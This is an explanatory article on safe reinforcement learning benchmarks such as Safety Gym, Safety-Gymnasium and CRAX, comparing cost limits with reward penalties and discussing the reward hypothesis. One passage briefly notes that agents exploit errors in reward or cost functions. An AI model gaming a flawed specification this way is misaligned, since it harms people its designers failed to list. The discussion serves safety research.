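# Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks that separate safety constraints from task reward

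## Reward, cost and the constrained decision problem

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulator. After every step it receives a number called the reward, and it gradually learns to earn more of it. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should also avoid harmful behaviour, such as a factory robot's arm hitting a nearby worker. Researchers compare methods using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of simulated tasks with agreed ways of scoring. Many benchmarks in this field give the agent a second number at each step, the cost, which records unsafe behaviour and nothing else. The agent then has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its total cost under a limit set in advance.

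### One robot and its reward

Point is the simplest robot in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks. It moves on a flat floor using two actuators, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Its task is to reach a green circle, which reappears somewhere else each time Point arrives. Point should also stay out of other circles, called hazards, that are scattered over the floor.

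The *state* is the full description of the scene at one moment: where Point is, how fast it is moving, and where the goal and hazards are. Point's sensors detect only part of the state, and the learning algorithm works from their readings. An *action* is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each actuator. A *policy*, written π, assigns a probability to every possible action in each state. In these benchmarks the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. An *episode* is one run from start to finish. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced the suite in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they used episodes of 1,000 steps. The simulator rearranges the floor before each episode.

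Point earns a little reward for every bit of progress towards the goal and more on arrival. The *return* adds these rewards up over the episode. Much of the theory uses a discounted sum, in which a reward *t* steps away counts for γ to the power *t*, with the discount factor γ somewhere between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value. Since both the policy and the simulator can involve chance, what matters is the expected return:

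$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

A decision problem that has these parts is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

### Adding a cost and a limit

The hazards do not affect that return. They are markings on the floor that do not block movement, so the quickest route to the goal can cross several of them.

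A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps everything above and adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the expected cumulative cost $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ exactly as they define the expected return, with the cost $c_i$ in place of the reward. A policy is *feasible* if it satisfies every limit, and the feasible set is

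$$\Pi_C = \{\pi : J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m\}$$

The problem is to find the policy in $\Pi_C$ with the highest $J_r$. Policies outside this set are excluded, however high their return. Policies within it are ranked only by return, so with a cost limit of 25, a policy with an average cost of 24 is preferred to one with an average cost of 0 if its return is higher. The limit applies to the average cost over episodes, so a feasible policy can still exceed it in a single episode.

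How much cost a given limit permits depends on whether costs are discounted. Achiam and colleagues discount them, whereas Ray and colleagues sum them without discounting over the 1,000 steps of an episode. If a policy incurs a cost of 1 on a steady fraction of steps, a limit of 25 on the undiscounted sum allows that fraction to be 2.5%. The same limit on the discounted sum, with γ = 0.99 and no end to the episode, allows 25%.

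Suppose, using invented figures, that Point has only two routes. The shortcut through the hazards has a return of 20 and a cumulative cost of 60, while the detour has a return of 12 and a cost of 5. If average cost is limited to 25, always taking the shortcut is infeasible. Always taking the detour is feasible but leaves most of the allowed cost unused. The best policy takes the shortcut at random in 4 episodes out of 11, which gives an average cost of exactly 25 and an average return of about 14.9. Without the limit, the best policy would take the shortcut every time.

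### The Lagrangian method

A Lagrangian method searches for such a policy by subtracting the excess cost from the return at a price, the penalty coefficient λ, and letting the price move. In the form that Ray and colleagues use, with one cost, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[\, J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

If a policy breaks the limit, $J_c(\pi) - d$ is positive, and the inner minimization can increase λ to make the loss arbitrarily large, which rules the policy out. If the policy keeps to the limit, the minimum is its ordinary return, and λ has no effect when the cost is exactly at the limit. In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy a little with the current λ and measuring the cost to update λ. Each update changes λ by a small multiple of $J_c(\pi) - d$, without letting it fall below zero. In the example of Point's two routes,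 λ starts at 0 and the policy takes the shortcut, so the cost is 35 over the limit and λ rises. At about 0.145, the two routes are worth the same. Above that, the policy takes the detour, the cost drops to 5, and λ falls again. OpenAI explained the idea with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. The weakness of this method is that it takes time to satisfy the limit. Achiam and colleagues point out that only the policy at the end of a converged run is sure to respect it, and earlier policies may not.

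### How costs reach the algorithm

The separation is visible in a single line of code. Gym, the OpenAI library whose interface much of the field adopted, has a function called `step` that advances the simulator by one action. Safety Gym leaves its form alone:

```python
next_observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
```

The environment returns the reward in its usual place and the costs in `info`, a dictionary for side information. This dictionary has a `cost_{kind}` entry for each kind of unsafe interaction that carries a cost, and a `cost` entry for the aggregate. The aggregate can be the sum of all the costs or an indicator that is 1 if any of them is nonzero. Ray and colleagues used the indicator in their experiments and put one limit on it, so touching a fragile object while standing in a hazard counts once.

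An algorithm written for ordinary reinforcement learning therefore runs on Safety Gym without changes. It never reads `info`, so its behaviour shows what happens without a safety constraint. The environment supplies a cost at each step but does not set the limit *d*. Ray and colleagues leave that choice to the system designer, so two laboratories can use the same environment and solve different problems.

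A later suite, Safety-Gymnasium, gave the cost its own place in the output. The sample loop in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page reads

```python
obs, reward, cost, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(act)
ep_ret += reward
ep_cost += cost
```

and keeps two running totals that never meet. This breaks compatibility with standard tools, which expect five items. The package description, PyPI's *Safety-Gymnasium*, accordingly offers wrappers that move the cost back into `info` and out again. The developers of the driving simulator MetaDrive also kept it there, under `info["cost"]`, as they document in MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*.

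### What Safety Gym contains

Safety Gym combines three robots, Point, Car and Doggo, with three tasks. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs, each with three controls, and must learn to walk before it can learn to walk safely, although Ray and colleagues designed it so that random movements should not tip it over.

Goal is the task described above. In Button, the robot must press the one highlighted by the simulator among several buttons on the floor. In Push, the robot must push a box into the goal area, and it is rewarded both for reaching the box and for moving the box to the goal.

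Five kinds of object can carry a cost. Hazards are flat circles. Vases are light blocks that represent fragile things, and the robot should neither touch nor move them. Pillars are rigid and immovable. Gremlins move around, so the robot has to keep out of their path. Touching a wrong button incurs a cost, but that button may become the right one a moment later, when touching it earns reward. By default, each cost is 1 on a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

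Every pairing of robot and task comes in three levels.

| Task | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach the goal | Hazards; one vase that costs nothing to hit | More hazards; vases that carry a cost |
| Button | Press the highlighted button | Hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, wrong buttons |
| Push | Push the box to the goal | Hazards; one pillar that costs nothing to hit | More hazards; pillars that carry a cost |

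That makes 27 environments. The nine at level 0 have no unsafe objects or constraint and are for debugging. If an algorithm cannot get Doggo to a goal on an empty floor, its failure at level 1 is little evidence of how it handles safety. The other 18 make up the actual benchmark. Because training on all of them takes a lot of compute, Ray and colleagues also propose a shorter list of six that includes each robot, task and constrained level at least once.

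The layouts are randomised to stop an agent from memorising one safe path. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set the cost limit *d* to 25 in every constrained environment. They included unconstrained algorithms partly to check that doing the task well does not by itself make an agent safe. Those algorithms reached high returns by incurring high costs.

### From Altman's book to CRAX

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) studies a single controller with several objectives, such as low delays, low losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. The publisher's table of contents lists a chapter on linear programming and the Lagrangian approach. Linear programming can exactly solve a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) if the number of states is finite and the transition probabilities are known, but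 a walking robot meets neither condition.

Achiam and colleagues applied the framework to neural networks with thousands of weights. Their algorithm, CPO, approximates the constrained problem close to the current policy and takes the step that should raise the return most while keeping the predicted cost under the limit. It computes the penalty coefficient from scratch at each update, whereas a Lagrangian method starts from the previous one. The theory bounds how far one such step can exceed the limit, but the practical version uses further approximations.

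Their test tasks already separated reward from safety constraints, as later benchmarks do. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay in a safe region narrower than the circle. There are no walls, so the agent can cross the region's boundary but incurs a cost when it does. In Gather, the agent earns reward for collecting green apples and must avoid red bombs.

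Two years later, Ray and colleagues complained that methods were hard to compare because papers used different environments and evaluation procedures. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism and Safety Gym as a common test, for reasons related to how engineers specify safety. Achiam co-wrote both papers. CPO had outperformed Lagrangian methods in the first but performed worse than them in the second.

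Environments remained scattered across papers after Safety Gym, and *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) again collected environments from recent papers into one code base. Safety Gym also relied on mujoco-py, a Python interface to the MuJoCo physics simulator, and support for mujoco-py ended after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite directly on MuJoCo, added robots, camera-based tasks and multi-agent tasks, and included a library of 16 algorithms. It also added the velocity tasks, which reward standard simulated walkers such as Hopper and Ant for running forwards and assign a cost when they exceed a speed limit. Researchers already used these tasks widely, but according to PyPI no official library existed and people built the costs themselves from `info`.

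Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built *CRAX*, the newest benchmark in this line, to run both simulation and training on graphics processors. On three tasks that exist in both suites, its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium, although Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few simulations in parallel. Their full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed close to a year. CRAX has eight robots and eight tasks. Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity are adapted from Safety-Gymnasium. The four new tasks include walking under a low ceiling and walking with certain feet off the ground.

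CRAX also has three levels per task, but they run from 1 to 3 and all include costs, whereas Safety Gym's level 0 is unconstrained. Tomilin and colleagues kept 25 as the default limit, which in Safety Gym allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Several costs in CRAX grow with the size of the violation, such as how far the robot's body rises above the ceiling height, so for those tasks the limit is not a number of unsafe steps.

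## Why designers state safety apart from the reward

CRAX keeps cost and reward as separate signals instead of subtracting every cost from the reward. Its developers think a merged reward leaves the designer to balance performance against safety by hand. Ray and colleagues had made the same case for Safety Gym in 2019. Without defending any particular algorithm, they argued that researchers should specify safety separately from the task, and that a limit on cost is the natural way to do so.

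Ray and colleagues start from ordinary safety engineering, in which engineers identify hazards, meaning circumstances that lead to harm, and keep the system away from them. A cost function with a limit follows the same approach. Ray and colleagues find other definitions of safety inadequate. Some researchers call an agent safe if its return varies little or stays above a minimum. But return measures how well the task is going, and an agent can earn a steady return while injuring people. Other researchers call an agent safe if it can undo whatever it does. Ray and colleagues accept this as a rule of thumb for some robots, but it also forbids good actions that can't be undone.

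### Finding the right penalty

A designer can put safety into the reward by subtracting a penalty whenever the agent comes near a hazard. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing, because it can avoid penalties by doing very little. Some value in between may give the required level of safety. Ray and colleagues object that there is no formula for calculating that value from the requirement, so the designer cannot check a candidate before training.

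OpenAI's example of the car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision shows the difficulty once it has some numbers. The ones here are invented. Say that training can produce two drivers. The careful one makes 8 trips a day and has 0.1 collisions, and the reckless one makes 12 trips and has 1 collision. With pay *p* per trip and a fine *f* per collision, the careful driver earns more when

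$$8p - 0.1f > 12p - f, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad f > \frac{4p}{0.9} \approx 4.44\,p$$

At a pay of 10 per trip, any fine above 44.4 favours care. At 20 per trip, the fine has to exceed 88.9.

| Pay per trip | Fine per collision | Careful driver earns | Reckless driver earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 75 | 70 |
| 20 | 50 | 155 | 190 |
| 20 | 100 | 150 | 140 |

Only the pay rises between the first row and the second. Collisions are just as harmful and the fine is the same, but training would now produce the reckless driver. The same thing can happen in a simulated task when someone rescales the reward to speed up learning and forgets to rescale the penalty.

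A limit of 0.2 collisions a day doesn't need to change when the pay per trip does, because only the careful driver meets it at either rate. Strictly speaking, the best policy under this limit is a mixture, as with Point's two routes. Driving recklessly one day in nine and carefully on the others gives about 8.4 trips and exactly 0.2 collisions a day on average. This mixture is also the same at either rate of pay.

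The designer knows how many collisions are acceptable long before knowing how many trips a careful driver can make. That makes a limit easier to set than a fine, because the four figures needed to calculate the fine describe drivers that do not exist until training has produced them. Once all four are known the calculation is easy, and for a fully known problem a suitable fine can often achieve the same result as a limit.

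Limits have a weakness too, because a designer may set one that is impossible to meet. If the limit were 0.05 collisions a day, neither driver would meet it, and a Lagrangian method would keep raising the fine forever. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure on purpose by requiring a simulated character never to touch the ground. The penalty coefficient grew without bound, the agent's estimates of future value diverged and its performance collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the penalty coefficients and the weight on the reward so that they always add up to 1.

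CRAX offers some evidence that a single fixed penalty transfers poorly across difficulty levels. Tomilin and colleagues tested an agent that subtracts costs from reward. It stayed within the cost limit on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, but on only two at the hardest.

### Limits that a designer can read

Roy and colleagues were more interested in saving designers work than in safety. They wanted to create video game characters that behave as instructed, and they considered the usual process slow, since an engineer writes a reward function, trains an agent, watches what it does, and then goes back to adjust the reward. They point out that even if a single reward can in theory express any goal, the right one may still be too complex for a person to find.

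Their first experiment measured how the search for suitable penalties grows as requirements are added. An agent in a small arena had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy from running out 99% of the time. They subtracted a penalty from the reward on each step that broke a requirement, and tried seven penalty sizes, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. Testing every combination therefore takes 7 training runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three.

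With the marker requirement alone, the agents trained with each of the seven penalties met it, and many also did well at reaching the goal. When Roy and colleagues added lava, which obstructs the task much more, only 2 of the 49 runs produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs did.

A finer grid might have found a setting that worked, and Roy and colleagues accept that expertise and better search strategies would help. Still, each new requirement multiplies the size of the search by seven, and the two successful settings in the second grid would have been hard to guess.

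Their alternative is to use only costs that are 1 when a named behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The cumulative cost is then proportional to how often the behaviour occurs. If $Z$ is the sum of the discount weights over an episode, then

$$\frac{J_c(\pi)}{Z} = \Pr(\text{the behaviour occurs at a step}), \qquad Z = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t$$

where the probability gives later steps less weight if γ is below 1. In practice, they just average the cost over all the steps in a batch of training data. The designer can therefore write "on lava at most 1% of the time" and use 0.01 as the limit. To require a behaviour instead of forbidding it, the designer swaps the 1 and the 0.

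This partly answers the objection that someone must still choose the limit, a choice that Ray and colleagues leave to the designer. Roy and colleagues admit that limits can be hard to choose by intuition, citing Zhang and colleagues (2020), who first trained an unconstrained agent to find the typical range of costs and then set their limits accordingly. That example weakens the claim that a designer knows the limit before training. Stating the limit as a frequency avoids the extra run, because a frequency always lies between 0 and 1 and is easy to interpret.

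People must still judge whether 1% is an acceptable amount of lava, whatever formalism they use. OpenAI defends stating safety separately on the grounds that "we pick outcomes" and leave the trade-offs to the algorithm. This defence seems right, though limited, because a regulator, an insurer and a passenger can argue about an acceptable collision rate, while hardly anyone could say whether a penalty of 0.25 per step is too low.

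In a harder version of the problem, Roy and colleagues imposed five requirements at once. The agent learned to satisfy all of them but failed at the task entirely, because almost any move towards the goal would have broken one. They got it moving by adding a sixth constraint, that the agent should reach its goal in 99% of episodes. Learning became much faster when the weight of that constraint could also boost the main reward. The agent then met its requirements and completed the task, and the method also worked with four requirements on a larger map with buildings and uneven ground. But the sixth constraint made part of the task a constraint, which blurred the line between what the agent should achieve and what it must avoid.

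The comparison with penalties is also less exact than it appears from the numbers. The agents in the two smaller penalty grids trained for 3 million steps each, while the agent with five constraints trained for 10 million. "Easier to specify" here means that it takes fewer training runs to get a satisfactory agent. Roy and colleagues did not compare how quickly designers finished with each method.

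### Harm during training

An agent trained with a penalty for unsafe behavior may end up safe but still do damage while it learns. This hardly matters in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world, where mistakes have real consequences, because interactions between people and AI systems are hard to simulate. They argue that a fixed penalty doesn't account for a requirement to be safe throughout training.

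Ray and colleagues propose stating the safety requirement as a constraint and satisfying it both during and after exploration. Satisfying the constraint throughout is much harder than stating it. A constrained Markov decision process defines which policies are acceptable but, as they say, does not provide a way to explore acceptably.

Seven years later, this is still a problem. Tomilin and colleagues tracked how far four constrained algorithms exceeded the cost limit while training on the easiest level of CRAX. In one task, a humanoid robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. All four algorithms met the cost limit by the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O's average excess over training was larger than the limit itself. The fourth algorithm stayed within the limit throughout but barely learned to run. On two navigation tasks, all four exceeded the limit noticeably.

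An agent that starts with no knowledge of hazards learns about them by running into them. Ray and colleagues noted that standard algorithms that keep no store of past experience must continue having accidents to keep learning from them. They suggested that algorithms with a memory or a learned model of the environment might do better.

This argument is a good reason to record costs separately throughout training, since a merged reward can rise while accidents become more frequent. It is a weaker reason to prefer a limit on costs to a penalty in the reward, because most current algorithms that are given a limit also violate it while they learn.

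### Enough safety

Multi-objective reinforcement learning also keeps the signals apart by treating the task and safety as two objectives. Its algorithms can produce a range of policies that balance the two differently. Ray and colleagues agree that their arguments for separation apply equally well to this approach. Their additional reason for choosing limits is that safety saturates. Once the requirement is satisfied, reducing the cost further does not make the system usefully safer. The cost limit marks that point, and multi-objective learning has no standard equivalent.

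A third, timid driver makes 5 trips a day and has 0.05 collisions. If the objectives are more trips and fewer collisions, none of the three drivers beats another on both, so someone has to choose among them after training. Under the limit of 0.2, the timid driver is clearly worse than the careful one, because it makes three fewer trips to gain safety that the limit doesn't require.

Whether a safety limit is appropriate depends on the hazard. A limit suits motor temperature, because a motor running well below its rated temperature gains little from running cooler still. Collisions are different, because halving the collisions of a car that already meets its target spares more people from injury, which may be worth three fewer trips. A designer who thinks so needs to weigh collisions against trips, and a limit discards the information needed to do that.

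Ray and colleagues do not hold to saturation consistently either. Between two agents that both satisfy the limit and have equal returns, they prefer the one with the lower average cost over training, on the grounds that equal amounts of cost usually correspond to equal amounts of risk. If so, cost below the limit matters too, and the limit is better understood as a minimum standard than as the point beyond which more safety adds no value.

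### Mistakes in the cost function

Agents are good at exploiting errors in their reward functions, and a designer can make errors in a cost function just as easily. If the cost function penalizes breaking vases but omits harm to cats, it won't deter the agent from running over a cat. Ray and colleagues report this criticism in their own paper. On this view, constrained reinforcement learning only moves the alignment problem, the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends, from one hand-written function to another. Much alignment research tries to avoid hand-written specifications by learning from human judgements.

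"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", which introduced Safety Gym, argues that separate safety constraints are compatible with learning from human data, because any technique that learns a reward from such data can learn a cost as well. It conjectures that safety requirements should be easier to learn and to transfer between tasks when they have their own function, and that agents should meet them more robustly, because learning algorithms generally need less data when they exploit the known structure of a problem. The paper suggests that the division between things to do and things not to do is that kind of structure. The Safety Gym experiments could not test this conjecture, since every cost in them was written by hand.

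In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) tested the first part of the reply. They assume the designer already has a good reward, such as the time a car takes to reach its destination, but cannot write down everything that counts as unsafe driving. Between rounds of training, an evaluator (a person or a program) looks at recordings of the agent's behaviour. Each recording is cut into segments, and the evaluator labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.

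It is hard to tell which moment made a segment unsafe. A direct statistical approach multiplies the probabilities that each moment was safe, but over long segments this product shrinks to almost nothing. A hundred moments that are each 95% likely to be safe give a product of about 0.6%. Chirra and colleagues use a cruder method that works better: they give every moment the label of its segment and train a classifier on these labels. Unsafe moments appear only in unsafe segments, while harmless ones appear in both, so the classifier assigns a cost of 1 to whatever it finds more often in unsafe segments.

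Suppose a car's approach to a busy junction is harmless but appears in 60 unsafe segments and 40 safe ones. The classifier will wrongly treat it as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough feedback, the ideal version of their method errs only in this way. It can overestimate the true cost but never underestimate it, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The overestimates make the policy somewhat more cautious than necessary. Shorter segments reduce this excess caution but give the evaluator more work. To save some of that work, the algorithm sends the evaluator only recordings that contain enough unfamiliar situations.

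On several Safety-Gymnasium tasks and in simulated driving, the reported results for an agent that learns a separate cost from feedback are close to those for an agent given the true cost function. This is good evidence that feedback can replace a hand-written cost. It is weaker evidence about whether a separate cost is easier to learn than a single merged reward, because testing that would require a comparison with an agent that learns the merged reward from the same feedback.

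The reply to the critics is also only partial. The proof assumes that the evaluator never misses an unsafe event, so the learned cost will omit any hazard the evaluator does not recognise. Chirra and colleagues also assume that the limit is known in advance, so someone still has to choose it.

Researchers have also applied the split to language models, which developers commonly train on people's judgements of their answers. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) cites three such projects: Safe RLHF for language models, Safe RLHF-V for models that also process images, and SafeVLA for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Safe RLHF fits a reward model to judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model to judgements of harm. It shows that the approach is workable outside robotics, but supporting the conjecture would also require evidence that two models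 learn safety better than one model trained on the same judgements.

### Carrying prohibitions to new tasks

Ray and colleagues' last argument is that prohibitions should transfer to new tasks better than goals do. A reward function for assembling widgets may be of little use to a robot assembling doodads, but a cost function for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building.

The example is persuasive, but it is a favourable case. Safety Gym's own cost for touching a wrong button would not transfer to another task, because the task determines which button is wrong. Such costs are part of the task, and keeping them in a separate function does not make them apply to other tasks.

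There is some evidence that a cost can transfer between agents, though Ray and colleagues' claim was about a change of task. Chirra and colleagues report that they could use a cost learned with one agent to train another from scratch, with a different body or different dynamics, without collecting more feedback. If a cost describes what happens in the world, it makes sense that it should still apply when the robot changes.

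Tomilin and colleagues transferred policies instead of costs, first training an agent without constraints on the hardest level of a CRAX task and then continuing its training with a constrained algorithm. This helped when a two-legged walker had to step around hazards, but not when the task was navigating to goals. With a robot arm, all but one of the algorithms ended up over the limit. An agent that first learns a task without constraints can evidently have trouble learning to follow them later, which is a reason to impose them early. The experiment does not show whether the constraint itself would transfer to other tasks.

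For language models, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) describe a framework that comes closer to the original idea. It learns natural-language constraints from good and bad examples, infers a task reward alongside them, and treats the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. They aim for the constraints to hold in new domains and against adversarial inputs, where ordinary training on human preferences often fails. A direct test of Ray and colleagues' conjecture would transfer such a learned constraint to a new task, separately transfer a single learned reward to the same task, and compare how often the two resulting systems cause harm.

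## When a penalty in the reward does the same work as a constraint

Some researchers doubt that a separate cost is ever needed. Their objection rests on what is now called the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received at each step. If this is right, a designer who cares about safety only has to find the right reward.

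Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, reads the hypothesis in two ways. It could be advice to work on single-reward problems first because progress there is fastest, and he largely agrees with that. It could also be the claim that one reward function is enough for any problem an agent might face, which he thinks constrained problems contradict.

### Two policies and one price

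Suppose an agent can choose between two policies. Policy A has a return of 10 and a cumulative cost of 50, and policy B has a return of 4 and a cost of 0. The cost limit is 25, so always running A would exceed it. Running A in half of the episodes and B in the other half gives an average return of 7 and an average cost of 25, which is the best the agent can do within the limit.

Now replace the limit with a fixed penalty coefficient λ. If the agent runs A in a fraction *q* of episodes, its penalised return is

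$$q\,(10 - 50\lambda) + (1-q)\cdot 4 \;=\; 4 + q\,(6 - 50\lambda)$$

The bracket on the right is positive when λ is below 0.12, so the agent should always run A. Above 0.12 the bracket is negative, and the agent should always run B. At exactly 0.12 the fraction makes no difference.

| λ | A | B | Even mixture | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | A, at a cost of 50 |
| 0.12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | All tie |
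| 0.14 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | B, at a cost of 0 |

No penalty coefficient makes the even mixture the only best choice. At 0.12, the mixture ties with always running A, which has twice the permitted cost, so an algorithm that maximises the penalised return could choose either.

Szepesvári calls the belief that the right coefficient solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy", and his argument covers any problem with finitely many states and actions. Merging reward and cost at a fixed coefficient produces an ordinary decision problem, which always has an optimal deterministic policy. But in some constrained problems, every deterministic policy is worse than some randomised one, so maximising the merged reward cannot be enough to find the constrained optimum. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks his moves uniformly at random, Alice does equally well with any strategy, but only uniform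 play protects her if Bob changes his.

Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that a problem with *n* limits has a best policy that randomises in at most *n* states, so a single cost limit requires randomising in at most one state. Some designers would refuse even that, since it is hard to explain why an autonomous car chose an action at random. In the example, a designer who rules out randomising has to settle for B, and any coefficient above 0.12 leads to B. In general, though, checking whether any policy that doesn't randomise meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

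A limit on average cost also makes the best policy depend on where episodes start, whereas an ordinary decision problem always has one policy that is best for every mix of starting points. In another of Szepesvári's examples, an agent that starts on the left can stay there and get 0 on both the reward and a second signal, or move right and get 1 in reward but −1 on the second signal. An agent that starts on the right gets 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the second signal must average at least 0. If every episode starts on the left, the agent must always stay. If three quarters do, it can move in up to a third of them, because the episodes that start on the right offset the losses.

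### What a goal must be like to fit in one reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* which goals a single reward can express. They describe a goal as preferences between lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to possible histories of what the agent observes and does. They prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can reproduce these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

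The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: any two lotteries can be compared, even if the result is indifference.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: if one lottery is preferred to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion keeps that order.
- Continuity: if one lottery is best and another worst, some mixture of them is exactly as good as any lottery ranked in between.

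Bowling and colleagues added the fifth condition, which concerns time. Adding the same step to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1. This factor depends only on that step and serves as the discount.

The two policies show that a cost limit can violate independence. B is preferred to A because A is infeasible. But the order reverses when each is mixed half and half with B, because B mixed with itself is still B, with a return of 4, while the mixture of A and B has a return of 7 and stays within the limit. Continuity fails as well. The even mixture of A and B is best, B is second and A is last, so some blend of the even mixture and A should be exactly as good as B. But adding any more of A pushes the average cost above 25, which makes the blend infeasible and therefore worse than B. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate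 both failures with an agent that makes two moves, each left or right.

Letting the reward depend on the whole episode would not help, because the limit applies to an average over many episodes, and no way of scoring episodes one at a time can express it. Doing so would remove the need for the fifth axiom, but independence and continuity would still be necessary.

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that a goal which violates independence is a bad goal. Under the limit of 25, a high-cost episode is acceptable because other episodes were harmless, though that doesn't help anyone hurt in the high-cost one. But people who set an acceptable accident rate reason the same way, and not all of them would agree to replace the rate with a penalty per accident. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who accepts the hypothesis must also accept that all goals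 are comparable and share a common measure. The strict version of the hypothesis is therefore false as a description of the goals designers actually state, but the mathematics doesn't settle whether they ought to state such goals.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied policies instead of preferences between lotteries. They defined tasks in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one task, the agent must always move in the same direction on a grid, but any direction is acceptable. In another, with two states and two actions, the agent must choose a different action in each state.

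A cost limit can produce the second pattern. Suppose a robot passes two junctions in every episode. Taking the shortcut at a junction earns 1 and costs 1, and the limit is 1. Without randomising, the best it can do is take exactly one shortcut, and either will do. Let *V* be the return under any merged reward that depends only on the junction and the choice made there. Then

$$V(\text{neither}) + V(\text{both}) = V(\text{first only}) + V(\text{second only})$$

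because each side counts all four possible choices once. If the two policies on the right share the highest value, the two on the left must have that value too. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore also makes it optimal to take both shortcuts, which breaks the limit.

This failure is fairly mild, because a designer who is happy with either acceptable policy can reward the first shortcut and penalise the second. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several reward signals together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Here, a second signal that counts shortcuts would be enough.

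Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that, for a finite and fully known environment, finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But they prove that even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for benchmarks that vary the layout or difficulty. It may partly explain why agents trained with the fixed penalty in CRAX stayed within the limit on most easy tasks but few hard ones, although ordinary training problems could also explain this.

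### Equal values without equal policies

People who think penalties and limits are interchangeable can point to a theorem by Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. For each penalty coefficient, define

$$g(\lambda) = \max_{\pi}\,\big[\,J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

This value is at least as high as the best return within the limit, because the second term never lowers the value of a feasible policy and raises it when the policy's cost is below the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes *g*. The duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best constrained return.

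With the two policies, *g* is the larger of 10 − 25λ (from A) and 4 + 25λ (from B). It falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 7 at λ = 0.12 and then rises. This minimum of 7 equals the return of the even mixture, so the gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero if the reward and cost signals are bounded and at least one policy satisfies every limit with some margin (Slater's condition). The result is surprising because the return, as a function of the policy, lacks the convexity that usually guarantees a zero gap.

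The proof represents each policy by how often it produces each state-action pair, discounted over time. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies, a third policy has the average of their frequencies, so its return and cost are also the averages of theirs. The best achievable return, plotted against the cost limit, therefore never curves upwards, and a standard theorem then gives a zero gap. In the example, the plot is the straight line 4 + 0.12*d for limits *d* between 0 and 50. Each extra unit of permitted cost raises the best achievable return by 0.12, which is the critical penalty coefficient.

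The theorem therefore gives the correct best return and the correct penalty weight λ, but not a unique policy. At λ = 0.12, policy A gives 10 − 3 = 7 and policy B gives 4 + 3 = 7, as does every mixture of the two. Paternain and colleagues describe penalised and constrained problems as equivalent because both trace out the same best trade-offs. In this example, however, the best trade-offs form a straight line from B to A, and a penalty can single out only those two policies, not the mixtures between them.

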